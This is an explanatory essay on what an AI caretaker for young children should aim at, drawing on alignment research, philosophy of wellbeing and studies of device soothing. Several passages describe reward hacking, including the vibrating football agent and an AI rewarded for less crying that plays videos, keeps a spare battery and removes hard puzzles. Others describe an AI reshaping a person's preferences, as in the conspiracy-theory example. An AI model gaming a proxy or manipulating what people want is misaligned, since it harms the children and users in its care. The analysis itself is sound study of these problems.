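# What should an AI caretaker aim at when the child cannot yet say what she wants?

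## Why can the child's own preferences not settle what the AI should aim at?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act in line with human wishes, interests or values. These can differ, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, or what morality requires as she or her society sees it. Each is a possible alignment target, meaning the thing an AI system should bring about or respect. The target is distinct from the signal that engineers use to train or check the system. A user's thumbs-up, for example, might stand for her pleasure, her considered wishes or her health. Often nobody has to decide which, because the same output,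 such as a correct train timetable, serves all three.

With a small child, the candidate aims conflict many times a day. An AI caretaker is an AI system with continuing influence over the daily life of someone who depends on others, whether it acts alone or beside human carers. Partial versions already exist. *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (University of Cambridge, March 2026) presents the first systematic study of how toys that converse through generative AI may affect development up to age five. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) cites nursing homes in Minnesota that began using robots with dementia patients in 2022, in a field where governments expect far too few human carers.

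Mira, who is two, fails at a puzzle, cries and reaches for a tablet. The AI that helps care for her can play a video, help her try the puzzle again, or call her grandmother in from the next room. Reaching for the tablet is the closest Mira comes to making a request. If the AI's job is to give her what she wants, it seems that it should play the video, and most existing methods would start from her reach.

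### Where an AI system's target comes from

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its designer must first put the whole target into numbers by writing a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. Christian describes a simulated football player that was given a small reward for taking possession of the ball. It learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, which counted as taking possession many times a second. Possession was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target, and it rose while the football got worse. An AI caretaker rewarded for minutes without crying might likewise increase those minutes while its care got worse. Parents make the same mistake. When the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, she tipped them back onto the floor to sweep them up again. But a parent uses praise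 as a short-term tactic within some larger aim, as Christian points out, while a reward-maximising system has no aim beyond its reward.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes what a person does, works out which reward function would explain it, and adopts that function as its own. Researchers at Stanford used this approach to teach a model helicopter stunts from the demonstrations of expert pilots. A toddler like Mira cannot demonstrate how to finish a puzzle or keep a sensible bedtime. Also, at any age, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and as Gabriel notes, choosing among them takes contestable assumptions about how rational the person is. Mira's reach for the tablet fits equally well with a wish for a cartoon, a wish to get away from the puzzle, or a wish for the adult who usually comes when she grabs it.

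In the third method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a system's behaviour. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do one after a few hundred answers, which took about an hour. Developers then applied the method to language. Paid raters compare two answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their verdicts, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. The person only has to recognise the target, not write it down or act it out. Experiments indicate that a two-year-old is a poor judge of this kind, and if her parents do the comparing instead, the system learns what they approve of.

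### The preference-based view and its assumptions

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the outlook behind these methods "preferentist" and break it into four theses. The first is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a single numerical function can represent. The second is that rational agents, including AI systems, maximise the expected value of such a function. The third is that an AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can, and the fourth is that one aligned with many people should do the same for their preferences added together. Few researchers explicitly hold all four, but most approaches to alignment assume at least two.

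The first thesis usually takes a precise form, known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes choice *c* is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from *c* and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to choosing the best option every time. An AI system can run the formula backwards, from choices to utilities. So the model allows for mistakes, provided they are noise: worse options become less likely the worse they are, and nothing else pulls the choice to one side.

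This view has much in its favor. It works from data a machine can get, economists have studied it for decades, and it lets the person herself, rather than a company or an engineer, decide what counts as good for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, but they object to extending it to a whole life. An assistant that serves someone across many situations for years would need her preferences to be static (they do not change), complete (she can rank any two options, or call them equal), acontextual (a ranking made in one setting holds in others) and asocial (they do not depend on other people's wishes and norms). Two years later, Kanwal and Tran (2026) find in *Constructive Alignment* that much of the field still treats preferences as fixed targets, despite a large body of evidence that people build their preferences through interaction,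 including interaction with AI.

That criticism is mainly about adults. In childhood the assumptions fail much harder, though not all at the same age.

For a newborn, completeness is the first assumption to fail. She roots for milk and cries when she is cold, and a carer can fairly call those wants. But she has no ranking of the options for vaccination or for who should bring her up, and watching her more closely will not uncover one. The other assumptions hardly apply, because she has so few preferences.

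A two-year-old can name some of her wants, but her answer to an either-or question may reflect the order of the options rather than her preference. In *Cake or broccoli?*, Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019) asked 24 children of about two to make choices for a toy bear, such as whether its shirt should be red or yellow. Much later, they asked the same questions about another bear with the options reversed. The children picked the last option 85.2% of the time when they answered aloud, but only 51.6% of the time, no different from chance, when they pointed at pictures. The researchers found the same bias in recorded conversations between parents and children, where it faded at around three. They suspect that children pick the last-named option because it is the one still in their working memory.

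Applying the Boltzmann formula to the spoken answers gives an absurd result. For two options, the natural logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in utility, so choosing the last option 85.2% of the time implies a utility difference of about 1.75/β in favour of whatever the adult said last. If the adult reverses the order of the options, the child's inferred preference reverses too. The model cannot represent this systematic error. But the questions concerned a bear's belongings, and a child who badly wants cake may manage to say so whatever the word order. An AI could also ask in both orders or hold up pictures, although an absence of order bias in pointing does not prove that the pointing expresses a lasting wish.

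Even with better questions, the other assumptions would remain doubtful. What Mira wants depends on whether she is tired and who is in the room, and it may change within ten minutes. It also depends on what her carers have offered her before. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, choosing something changes how much people like it, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. A toddler's preferences tend to be like this. If an AI has often handed Mira the tablet, it has helped cause the reaching it now observes.

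By eight, children have some usable preferences. In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry tested whether schoolchildren and undergraduates chose consistently. Participants picked a bundle of crisps and boxes of juice from each of eleven lists, and kept their choice from one list. Someone whose choices showed that she preferred bundle A to bundle B violated consistency if she took B when she could have had more than A. Random choosing produces between eight and nine violations on average. The second-graders, aged about seven, averaged 4.3, the eleven-year-olds 2.1 and the undergraduates 2.0. Among the seven-year-olds, 26% made no violations, compared with 62% of the eleven-year-olds and 65% of the undergraduates.

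So an AI could sensibly let an eight-year-old choose her own snack. Stable preferences, however, are wants that last, fit together and survive some reflection, so that another agent could act on them. The experiment tests only whether wants fit together, for two goods in one sitting, and Harbaugh and colleagues warn that participants who passed it might fail a harder test. It provides no evidence that an eight-year-old has settled views about her schooling or her teeth, or that she will still hold her current views at eighteen. The assumption that preferences are static fails most seriously for her, while completeness fails only in places.

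### What could be good for a child, if not what she wants

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to align an AI system with the standards of its role and to treat preferences as evidence. For a general-purpose system, the role is that of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the person wants, leaves hard choices to her, respects the values behind her requests and does not harm others on her behalf. This role suits someone who already has values of her own, but Mira's are still forming, partly under the caretaker's influence. An assistant who takes no view on which option is best would also leave a crying two-year-old to work it out herself. An AI caretaker can still be aligned with its role, but the standards should be those of a good carer. Any account of what a good carer aims at must include the child's wellbeing, a term philosophers use for what is good for a person in itself,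 as opposed to what is useful to her or morally good.

Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. It applies as easily to a newborn as to an adult, since both can feel pleasure and pain, but many philosophers doubt that feelings are all that matters.

According to desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes versions that count her present desires, her desires over her whole life, or the desires she would have if she knew all the relevant facts. Desire theory is the theory of well-being closest to preference-based alignment.

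According to objective list theory, certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Its defenders then have to say what belongs on the list and why.

According to a hybrid theory, a life goes well when the person takes satisfaction in things that are objectively worthwhile. A child therefore doesn't benefit from a friendship she gets no satisfaction from, or from delight in something worthless.

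The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, focuses on what a person is really able to do and be. A functioning is something she actually does or is, such as playing or being nourished, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if she chooses to. Gabriel notes that measures based on this idea have gained some agreement across cultures.

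Most philosophers assume that one theory of well-being must fit everyone whose life can go well or badly, but some think that children need their own. Skelton, who holds the second view, argues in *Children and well-being* (2018) that desire theory fails for children because the desires one can fairly attribute to a child are too few and too shallow to cover everything that matters to how her life is going. For example, Mira has nothing that would count as a desire to learn to talk well or to have a secure bond with her grandmother, but both matter a great deal to how well her life goes.

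Asking what Mira would want if she were informed works less well than it does for an adult who lacks a fact or two. Mira is two, and someone who understood the long-run effects of screens and secure attachment would be so different from her that it is unclear what would make that person's wishes Mira's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds a logical difficulty. If a person does not actually desire a thing, giving it to her satisfies no desire. A theory that says it benefits her anyway is really an objective list theory, on which some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them, and it uses imagined desires to find out what those things are.

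Philosophers also disagree about whether wellbeing can depend on a person's attitudes, and infants are the test case. Eden Lin argues in *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017) that if a theory of this kind gives false results for newborns, that may be reason enough to reject it, even if its author meant it only for adults. A draft reply, *In defence of welfare subjectivism*, proposes that wellbeing depends on a person's judgements about what is good for her if she can make any, and otherwise on her desires. This gives newborns a wellbeing of their own, as Lin's challenge requires. But it gives a caretaker little guidance, because it relies on the same few desires that Skelton finds too meagre.

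### On what grounds can a carer say no?

Anyone who looks after a toddler regularly refuses her requests. The case of adult users is far less clear. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that supports human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist a user's stated or short-term preferences for her longer-term good. Christian starts with parents and lists four reasons a carer might refuse a child's request.

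A carer may overrule a child simply because she has goals of her own. She does not want the child electrocuted, and that matters more to her than the child's wish to push something metal into a socket. Christian sees a collective version of this when chatbots refuse to help build a bomb because the developers, the state or the people who rated the answers would object. This is an honest reason to refuse, but it makes what the AI aims at depend on whose goals it has adopted.

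The carer may instead speak for the child's future self, the adult who will be glad that someone limited the sweets and the screen time. This keeps the authority with the child, but it relies on preferences that do not yet exist.

A carer can also appeal to the child's own higher purposes. This assumes that people's goals conflict and that some deserve more weight than others. Of the four grounds, this is the only one that relies only on what the child wants now, and it works only if she has such purposes. Mira may want to finish the puzzle more deeply than she wants the tablet, but she may also have forgotten the puzzle.

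Finally, the carer may have some objective notion of wellbeing and care about what is good for the child as well as what she asks for. Christian cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that "wanting" and "liking" are distinct systems in the brain. A streaming company knows precisely what people click on and how long they watch, but much less about whether a late night of television did them any good. From a complete log of Mira's reaches for the tablet, an AI could likewise learn what she goes for, but not whether the video is good for her, or even whether she enjoys it.

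## Should the AI aim at making the child feel good?

When Mira cries over her puzzle, we naturally want her to feel better. According to hedonism, how well her life goes depends only on how much pleasure and pain she feels. An AI caretaker that accepted hedonism would try to give her the largest possible surplus of pleasure over pain across her whole life. It would not have to play the video, because ten pleasant minutes now might lead to more unhappiness later.

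### The case for hedonism about children

A toddler has few desires, which is a problem for desire theory but not for hedonism. Mira's earache is bad for her whether or not she has plans, values or any idea of what a good life is, and the same is true of a dog's earache.

Hedonism also fits much of what people already believe about children. Skelton (2015), in *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children*, rejects the theory but grants that it has much in its favor. Relieving a child's pain is good for her, and so is letting her get excited about the Easter Bunny. Play and friendship matter because children enjoy them and would be much less happy without them. Skelton notes in his later chapter that hedonism also offers a common measure when goods conflict. If Mira can either stay with her friends or go home for a story, a hedonist knows to compare the pleasure each would bring her, though this is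 hard in practice.

It also protects children from adults' ambitions. The Uehiro Centre's *Achievement and the welfare of children* (2009), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, lists reasons to doubt that achievement is good in itself. One is that achievement seems to require a kind of responsibility, which people may lack if their actions result from blind causal processes. According to the post, none of these reasons is decisive, but if hedonists are right, a single-minded focus on achievement may be harming children. An AI that drilled Mira in puzzles to make her reach milestones early would be making this mistake.

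Some philosophers accept a view of this kind for children but not for adults. Skelton names Wayne Sumner and Colin Macleod, though he says only that they "seem to think so". Sumner's view is not quite hedonism, because he thinks happiness includes more than pleasure, since a child can be contented without enjoying anything in particular, or glum without being in pain. He holds that for a young child, faring well means finding her life satisfying on balance. For adults he adds conditions about information and autonomy that a toddler could not meet. R. B. Brandt, who based adults' good on the desires that would survive full exposure to the facts, went further than Sumner. He thought it obvious that we want to make children happy and spare them distress, and he seems to have thought that this was all we want for them.

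On Sumner's version, an AI would have to do more than free Mira from pain, but the version also requires her to make some judgement about how her life feels. Skelton thinks even a very young child can make a minimal judgement of that sort, but allows that an infant's wellbeing may consist partly in feelings that involve no judgement.

### False friends and an afternoon of television

The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Skelton imagines a child in the machine. She would seem to have devoted parents and close friends, would be happier than she could be outside, and would never find out that none of it was real. If happiness is all that matters to her wellbeing, the machine is the best place for her. An AI caretaker could do something similar on a smaller scale by giving her simulated playmates who never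 tire of her or take her toys.

Most people would refuse to plug a child into a machine that would make her happy, but their refusal might have nothing to do with her wellbeing. Parents have a duty to look after their children themselves, and leaving a child to a machine seems to breach it. Skelton replies that if happiness were the only thing good for a child, loving parents would feel torn between this duty and their child's interests. Except in rare cases they don't, which suggests that they think the machine would deprive her of something good for her, such as real play and real relationships. The argument depends on a guess about how parents would react. Parents who doubted that the machine would work might not feel torn either.

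Hedonists can answer that friendship and play matter because they reliably produce happiness. People who chase happiness directly tend to miss it, so it makes sense to treat friendship as if it were good in itself. Skelton replies with a case in which a child can spend the afternoon playing with friends or watching television. She will enjoy both equally, and neither is likely to do more for her happiness in the long run. A hedonist should be indifferent, but most of us still think playing with friends is better for her. The case is neat, but it is hard to be sure we have set aside everything we know about what friends do for a child later on.

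Sharon Hewitt offers a more radical reply, which is to debunk the intuition itself. She argues that our intuitions about what is good for us are poor evidence because habit, culture and a liking for whatever the people around us approve of have shaped them. Evolution may have shaped them too. Skelton answers that hedonists rely on the same kind of evidence. Mill argued for hedonism from what people desire and Sidgwick from intuition, and if neither counts, nobody can defend any view of what is good for a person. Hewitt thinks pleasure is a special case because we experience its goodness directly when we feel it. But Skelton points out that evolution could have produced that impression as well, since creatures that found pleasure good would have been more likely to survive and reproduce.

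The debunking argument, if it works, works against both sides. That is a weaker result than showing that our intuitions about friendship are reliable, and a hedonist can accept it. But an AI caretaker can act before the dispute is settled. If Mira would enjoy two afternoons equally, both now and later, choosing the one with real friends loses her nothing if hedonism is true and may benefit her if it is false.

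Skelton concludes that happiness is necessary for a child to fare well, but not sufficient, so he adopts a hybrid theory. He imagines a child who loves working her way up to the top ice hockey team but feels nothing once she is on it. She may have reasons to keep playing, such as her promise to her teammates. But someone who knows she will never enjoy it again can't credibly tell her that playing is for her own good.

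### Wanting and liking

Suppose the AI's designers accept all this and want it to find out what Mira enjoys. The easiest evidence to collect is what she reaches for, but she may reach for things she doesn't enjoy.

Berridge uses "wanting" for the pull of a reward and "liking" for the pleasure of getting it. The two usually go together, but animal experiments have separated them. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them. Yet they still lick their lips when they taste sugar water, much as healthy rats do. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system can make an animal work harder for a reward without any sign that it enjoys the reward more.

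Reaching, asking and clicking are mainly evidence of wanting. Christian observes that a system that infers a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour, and then adopts them, enables his gambling. Mira could likewise still strongly want the tablet long after the videos have stopped giving her much pleasure.

Faces are better evidence of liking. Newborn babies, like rats, make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes before anyone could have taught them to. But a lick of the lips only shows that a baby likes a taste in that moment, not whether she is having a good week.

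### How can an AI read feelings that a child cannot report?

Hospitals already have to judge pain in patients who can't describe it, so their methods are the natural starting point for an AI. One common scale, FLACC, is named for the five things an observer scores: face, legs, activity, cry and consolability. Each gets 0, 1 or 2 points, for a total of 0 to 10.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
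|---|---|---|---|
| Face | no particular expression, or a smile | occasional grimace or frown, withdrawn | frequent or constant quivering chin, clenched jaw |
| Legs | relaxed | uneasy, restless, tense | kicking, or drawn up |
| Activity | lying quietly, moves easily | squirming, shifting, tense | arched, rigid or jerking |
| Cry | none | moans or whimpers | steady crying, screams or sobs |
| Consolability | content, relaxed | calms with touch, talk or distraction | difficult to comfort |

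A toddler scores 7 if she frowns now and then (1), kicks (2), squirms (1), sobs (2) and settles when her father talks to her (1). Nurses would usually treat this as severe pain if she had just had an operation. But a child who is furious about bedtime could get the same score, so an observer has to know what has just happened. The scale also doesn't measure pleasure. A mildly contented child and a delighted one both score 0, so an AI that aimed only at low scores would have no reason to prefer delight.

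Software that recognises pain from video or sound has these limits too, because someone has to label the recordings it is trained on. If nurses supply the labels, "90% accurate" means that the software matches the nurses' labels 90% of the time. Its accuracy about the child's pain could be lower if the nurses tend to miss, say, the pain of babies too exhausted to cry. Developers can instead label each clip by the event, counting a heel prick as pain and a nappy change as no pain. This avoids the nurses' errors, but it treats every heel prick as painful and doesn't measure how much each one hurt. Cry recognition has a similar problem, because a parent who labels a cry as hunger is often guessing, and a feed may stop the crying because the baby is being held.

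A monitor that alerts a nurse to a baby who may be in pain can still do a lot of good even if it is often wrong, because the nurse will go and look. Rewarding an AI for lowering the monitor's pain score is much riskier, because the AI then has a reason to lower the score by any means that works.

### What a reward for less crying would teach

Suppose an AI loses a point for every minute that Mira cries, and she gets upset five times a day. Playing the video stops her crying in half a minute, while helping her with the puzzle takes five minutes. The AI would lose 2.5 points a day by playing the video and 25 by helping, so it plays the video.

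Making the AI look further ahead won't change its choice unless help eventually brings Mira's crying below what the video achieves. Suppose that with help she learns to cope, and after a year each upset lasts only one minute. Helping then loses 5 points a day, which is much better than before but still worse than the video. As long as the tablet is always at hand, the score never reflects what Mira has failed to learn. The score would reflect it when the battery dies, but the AI's best response to that would be to keep a spare.

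The AI could do better still by preventing the upset. It could put away the hard puzzles and keep her away from other toddlers because they grab things. A child brought up like this might cry very little but still have a poor life, even by a hedonist's standards, since she would miss the pleasure of finishing a hard puzzle.

Measuring a child's body does not solve the problem that she cannot yet say what she wants. *Tactile regulation with pocket-sized robots* studies hand-held robots meant to calm children, and focuses on reducing the children's movement and heart rate. Less movement and a lower heart rate are reasonable signs of calm in a restless classroom, but a child may also sit still because she is absorbed in a cartoon or has given up.

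Parents already face a version of this incentive. In the interviews for *Exploring the Beliefs of Latine Mothers and Fathers from Diverse Backgrounds*, 90% of parents said that mobile devices helped them manage their young children's behaviour in difficult moments. One mother, Lorena, said that when her baby screams in public, people look at her, and her first reaction is "here's my phone so you could be quiet". Her wish for quiet is understandable, and it has as much to do with the onlookers as with the baby.

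### What happens to children whose parents calm them with devices?

If distraction only postpones distress, children who often get a device when they are upset should later have more trouble with their emotions. Researchers have followed several groups of children to test this.

Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician, argues in Michigan Medicine's *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire* that a device draws a child's attention away from a feeling without teaching her any skill for managing it. Radesky's team followed 422 children aged three to five for six months. At the start and after three and six months, parents rated how likely they were to hand over a device when the child was upset, and described the child's behaviour. Among boys, more use of devices for calming at three months predicted more emotional reactivity, such as sudden changes of mood, at six. The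 standardised coefficient was 0.20, so a boy one standard deviation higher on device use was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on reactivity later. Among especially energetic, impulsive children the coefficient was 0.11, and reactivity predicted later device use about as strongly (0.13). The researchers found no such link among girls, or among boys over the first three months. The result for boys is probably not due to chance, but the one for energetic children could be, given how many subgroups and intervals the team examined.

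A longer study supports the same conclusion. In *Cure for tantrums?*, Konok, Binet and colleagues (2024) surveyed 265 families in Nova Scotia when the children were about three and a half, and again a year later. Children whose parents regularly calmed them with devices at the first survey scored 0.30 points higher on a seven-point anger scale at the second, after accounting for the child's earlier behaviour, total screen time, the parents' stress and family income. They also scored 0.18 points lower on effortful control, the ability to hold back an impulse and keep one's attention on something, but did not differ in impulsivity.

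These differences are small. A child's earlier anger predicted her later anger about four times as strongly as device use did. Konok and colleagues write that the practice "hinders" the development of self-regulation, but their study design cannot establish that. They also describe a two-way relationship, but the evidence that angry children get devices more often was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). The first survey took place during a pandemic lockdown, when many families relied on screens more than usual.

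*Evolving media use in early childhood* (Coyne, Maximiano Almeida and colleagues, 2026) started with younger children, following 467 of them from the age of about 18 months. Those whose parents used media more to calm them at the start had more externalising problems, such as hitting, years later (β = 0.19). But using media to keep a child busy while the parent got things done predicted the same problems at least as well (β = 0.23). If the harm came specifically from interrupting a child's distress, one would expect calming to be the stronger predictor, and it was not. Neither kind of use predicted anxious or withdrawn behaviour.

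UC Irvine's *Parental reliance on digital devices to calm youngsters* (2026), a press release, describes a study of 210 families with children aged 9 to 30 months. Mothers under more stress used devices more to calm or distract their children. Their children then had more behaviour problems, which were associated with more stress for the mothers. Fathers' device use also predicted behaviour problems, though the fathers' own stress did not explain it. According to the release, the study does not establish causation.

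The link could easily arise without the devices doing any harm. A review, *Correlates of mobile device use in young children*, links parental stress to more device use. An exhausted parent may hand over the phone more often, have less patience for everything else and describe the same tantrum as worse. Konok and colleagues adjusted for stress, but Coyne and colleagues did not adjust for stress, parents' mental health or household chaos. In all three studies above with published figures, parents reported both their own habits and their children's behaviour, and a single question measured the use of devices for calming. Nobody randomly assigned families to use devices or do without them.

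The average may also hide differences between families. Jane Shawcroft and colleagues followed children from about age two and a half to seven and a half and studied their ability to resist impulses and adapt to change. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Is screen time really calming kids?* (2026), in most families the child's abilities and the parents' use of screens influenced each other. In one small group, screen use seemed to influence the child's abilities but not the reverse, and parents in that group were more likely to report depression. There is also some evidence of benefits. BYU, which runs the project, reports in *Media use regulation* that some children whose parents used media to help regulate their emotions showed more empathy.

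So the evidence doesn't show that an occasional video harms a child, and a parent who uses one on a long flight has little to worry about. An AI's designers have more reason for caution. In Radesky's study, fewer than one parent in ten was "very likely" to offer a device to an upset child. An AI rewarded for less crying would offer one nearly every time, for years, and no study has followed a child through that.

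### Why severe distress is different

The objections to hedonism mostly concern pleasure. A child's happiness with imaginary friends may be worth less than happiness with real ones, but her terror of an imaginary monster is just as bad for her as terror of a real one. Skelton argues that Nozick's experience machine gives us no reason to think that illusory unhappiness counts for less.

Rachels (1998) argues in *Hedonic value* that severe pain gives the person who feels it evidence that it is bad in some way. A baby can't put that evidence into words, but she does feel the pain. On rival theories of well-being, the pain is also bad for her, though for different reasons. For a desire theorist, it is bad because she wants it to stop. On a hybrid theory, she cannot fare well while she is miserable. Some objective lists include freedom from suffering, and even a list that left it out would have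 to include sleep, play and affection, which severe pain makes impossible.

An AI caretaker can therefore try to relieve severe distress without first deciding which theory is true. If Mira needs a blood test and a cartoon makes it less frightening, the AI should play the cartoon. Some frustration with a puzzle, however, may be worth going through.

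## Can the AI aim at what the child will later want?

A carer who sends Mira back to her puzzle might say that Mira will thank her one day. At two, Mira has few wants for an AI to serve, but at thirty she will have many, along with opinions about her own childhood. An AI caretaker could take those opinions as its alignment target and treat her now as she will later wish it had treated her. It could then refuse her the tablet while still deferring to her own later view.

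### A wager on later approval

Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are betting that she will come to see the wisdom of it. Carter (1977) developed this into a theory in *Justifying Paternalism*. She defines paternalism as coercive interference with a person mainly to protect or promote that person's welfare, and she justifies it by actual consent. Van De Veer (1979) reports in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* that Carter accepts consent before the act, consent after it, and even a disposition to consent afterwards if asked or given a relevant fact. A toddler can't consent beforehand, so the justification for restricting her depends on her later consent or her disposition to give it.

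A person can be grateful for an act without consenting to it afterwards. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that consenting to an act means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into the bag. You may be glad he did it and still want him to pay for the bag. An adult Mira could also be glad of something her AI did and still hold that it wronged her. If the AI aims for a high rating from her at thirty, that rating will measure how glad she is but not whether she thinks the AI wronged her.

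Mira might also die before she can approve of anything. Chwang answers that consent in advance has a similar weakness, since a surgeon may operate on convincing but faked evidence of consent. In both cases we can judge the act by what the person acting could reasonably expect.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks when parents can justify a decision by saying "you'll be glad I did it", and sees several advantages in this reasoning. Parents already use it for piano lessons and unfamiliar food. When people disagree about what is best for a child, it directs parents to the child's own attitudes. They don't have to imagine her future life from the inside, because they can ask people who have lived something like it. Hearing parents of a deaf baby, for instance, can talk to deaf adults. An AI could draw on far more testimony than any parent, but none of it would come from adults whom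 an AI had looked after since infancy.

### How an upbringing produces its own approval

The main problem with aiming at what the child will later want is that the carer helps to shape what she will want. Howard discusses a case from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist considers a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another. Afterwards the patient will sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist can defend the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but the only reason he can give for her gladness is that he will have treated her, which explains her approval without justifying it or the treatment.

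The same circularity appears in debates about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards. Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that a nudge into a life-changing experience may pass this test only because the experience changed the person's values.

Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, and nobody objects to education for changing what children care about. The value of later approval depends on whether the grown child has reasons of her own. A woman whose parents made her learn the piano can explain what is good about music without mentioning her parents. Rawls's patient may have no such reasons to give if the treatment simply implanted her approval.

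For a brainwashed adult, Chwang would give more weight to the opinion she held before the brainwashing. Children may have no earlier opinion. Children raised in a cult never had the chance to object to its teaching, and the same is true of children who receive an excellent education. Chwang concludes that the difference must lie in how they came to hold their opinions, since brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning. He leaves open exactly which ways of shaping opinions are legitimate.

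His distinction is hard to apply to a baby, who has little reasoning to bypass. A grandmother who sings to Mira every night may give her a lifelong love of singing through habit and affection alone. If influence that bypasses reasoning is always wrong, then so is most good care of babies. But exempting babies would mean the test does not constrain an AI in the years when it could shape a child most.

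### Why later gladness can be a poor reason now

Even without manipulation, a correct prediction that someone will be glad of a choice can be a bad reason to make it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case where such a prediction is a good reason. She should stay in to write her paper because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. Then she imagines a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl conceives now, she will love her child and be glad that he exists. Her gladness will be reasonable, and she won't be mistaken about any of the facts. But she should still wait until she is older.

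Harman traces the error to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires: if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. Beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't change, so a better-informed future self is an expert worth following. But preferences can reasonably depend on whom we love, and that changes. The mother is glad because she loves a particular child, who doesn't exist when the girl makes her choice.

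People are attached to themselves in much the same way. Harman says that one fact that undermines this kind of reasoning is a person's inability to identify with who she would have been otherwise. Almost no one can identify with who she would have been after an entirely different upbringing. So an AI can treat the adult Mira as an expert on whether an operation left her in pain, but her preference for being the person she is does not show that the AI should have made her that person.

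The reasoning works when the same fact makes the act good and makes the person glad of it. Brushing a toddler's teeth is an example. Toothache is bad for Mira whatever sort of adult she becomes, and almost any adult she could become will be glad that somebody brushed her teeth.

Harman also has a case against the view that, if the child will be glad either way, the AI should choose whatever will make her more glad. Mary has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, so she should not have one. But she would be intensely glad of the fifth child if she had it, and much less intensely glad of having been prudent if she didn't.

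### Wants that have shrunk to fit

Howard retells a story about an old clown of the Fratellini family who, on French television, blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child. The injury had given him the comical walk that a clown needs. If a child's later approval were enough to justify what a parent did, the father would have done nothing wrong.

Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit the available options adaptive preferences. On Jon Elster's account, which Howard follows, a person whose options disappear comes, without noticing, to prefer something she can still have. Martha Nussbaum counts such a preference as adaptive only if what the person settles for is worse, and Anita Superson ties the idea to oppression. Elster's version suits Howard because it doesn't require the father to agree that clowning is a poor life. Because the father breaks his son's legs to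 close off other paths, he can't tell whether the son's later gladness will be a fair judgement of clowning or a way of coping, so he can't rely on it.

Howard's remedy is for the parent to ask, for every option, whether the child would approve and whether that approval would be trustworthy, but not *how much* she would approve. The father should leave his son's legs alone, because the boy will then be glad and will have good reason to be.

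The test often gives no answer. Harman and Howard both discuss parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that lets many deaf people perceive speech. Harman thinks they should choose the implant, because deafness closes off more than deaf culture can make up for. Howard does not accept that comparison, and many deaf people reject it. Both philosophers agree that the child could reasonably be glad of either choice. Howard thinks the parents then have to keep deliberating on other grounds.

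An unjust origin does not always discredit a preference. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) discusses a parent, Holt, whose preferences changed under pressure from an unjust society and within an unjust relationship. The post argues that these preferences may still be a basis for consent, and it stresses the role of attention. Raising a child made Holt attend to parts of that work and see them differently. Mira might come to love gardening in a similar way, because her grandmother had a garden and there was little else to do. If she has spent years looking closely at plants, her love of them is more than resignation. But an AI caretaker cannot use attention alone as the test, because a stream of videos also holds a child's attention very well.

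### A model in which the reward function can change

The standard model behind reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a single fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything about her that affects how she evaluates what happens. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The AI's action now helps to determine both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state:

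T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would now score this at −100, but once the AI had turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would score each further showing at +100. Bob now wants the AI never to show him the theories, but if it did, he would come to want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

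A child's upbringing can have this structure. Suppose an AI has to choose between two upbringings for Mira, one mostly on screens and one with a wide mix of people, places and activities. The numbers in this example are invented.
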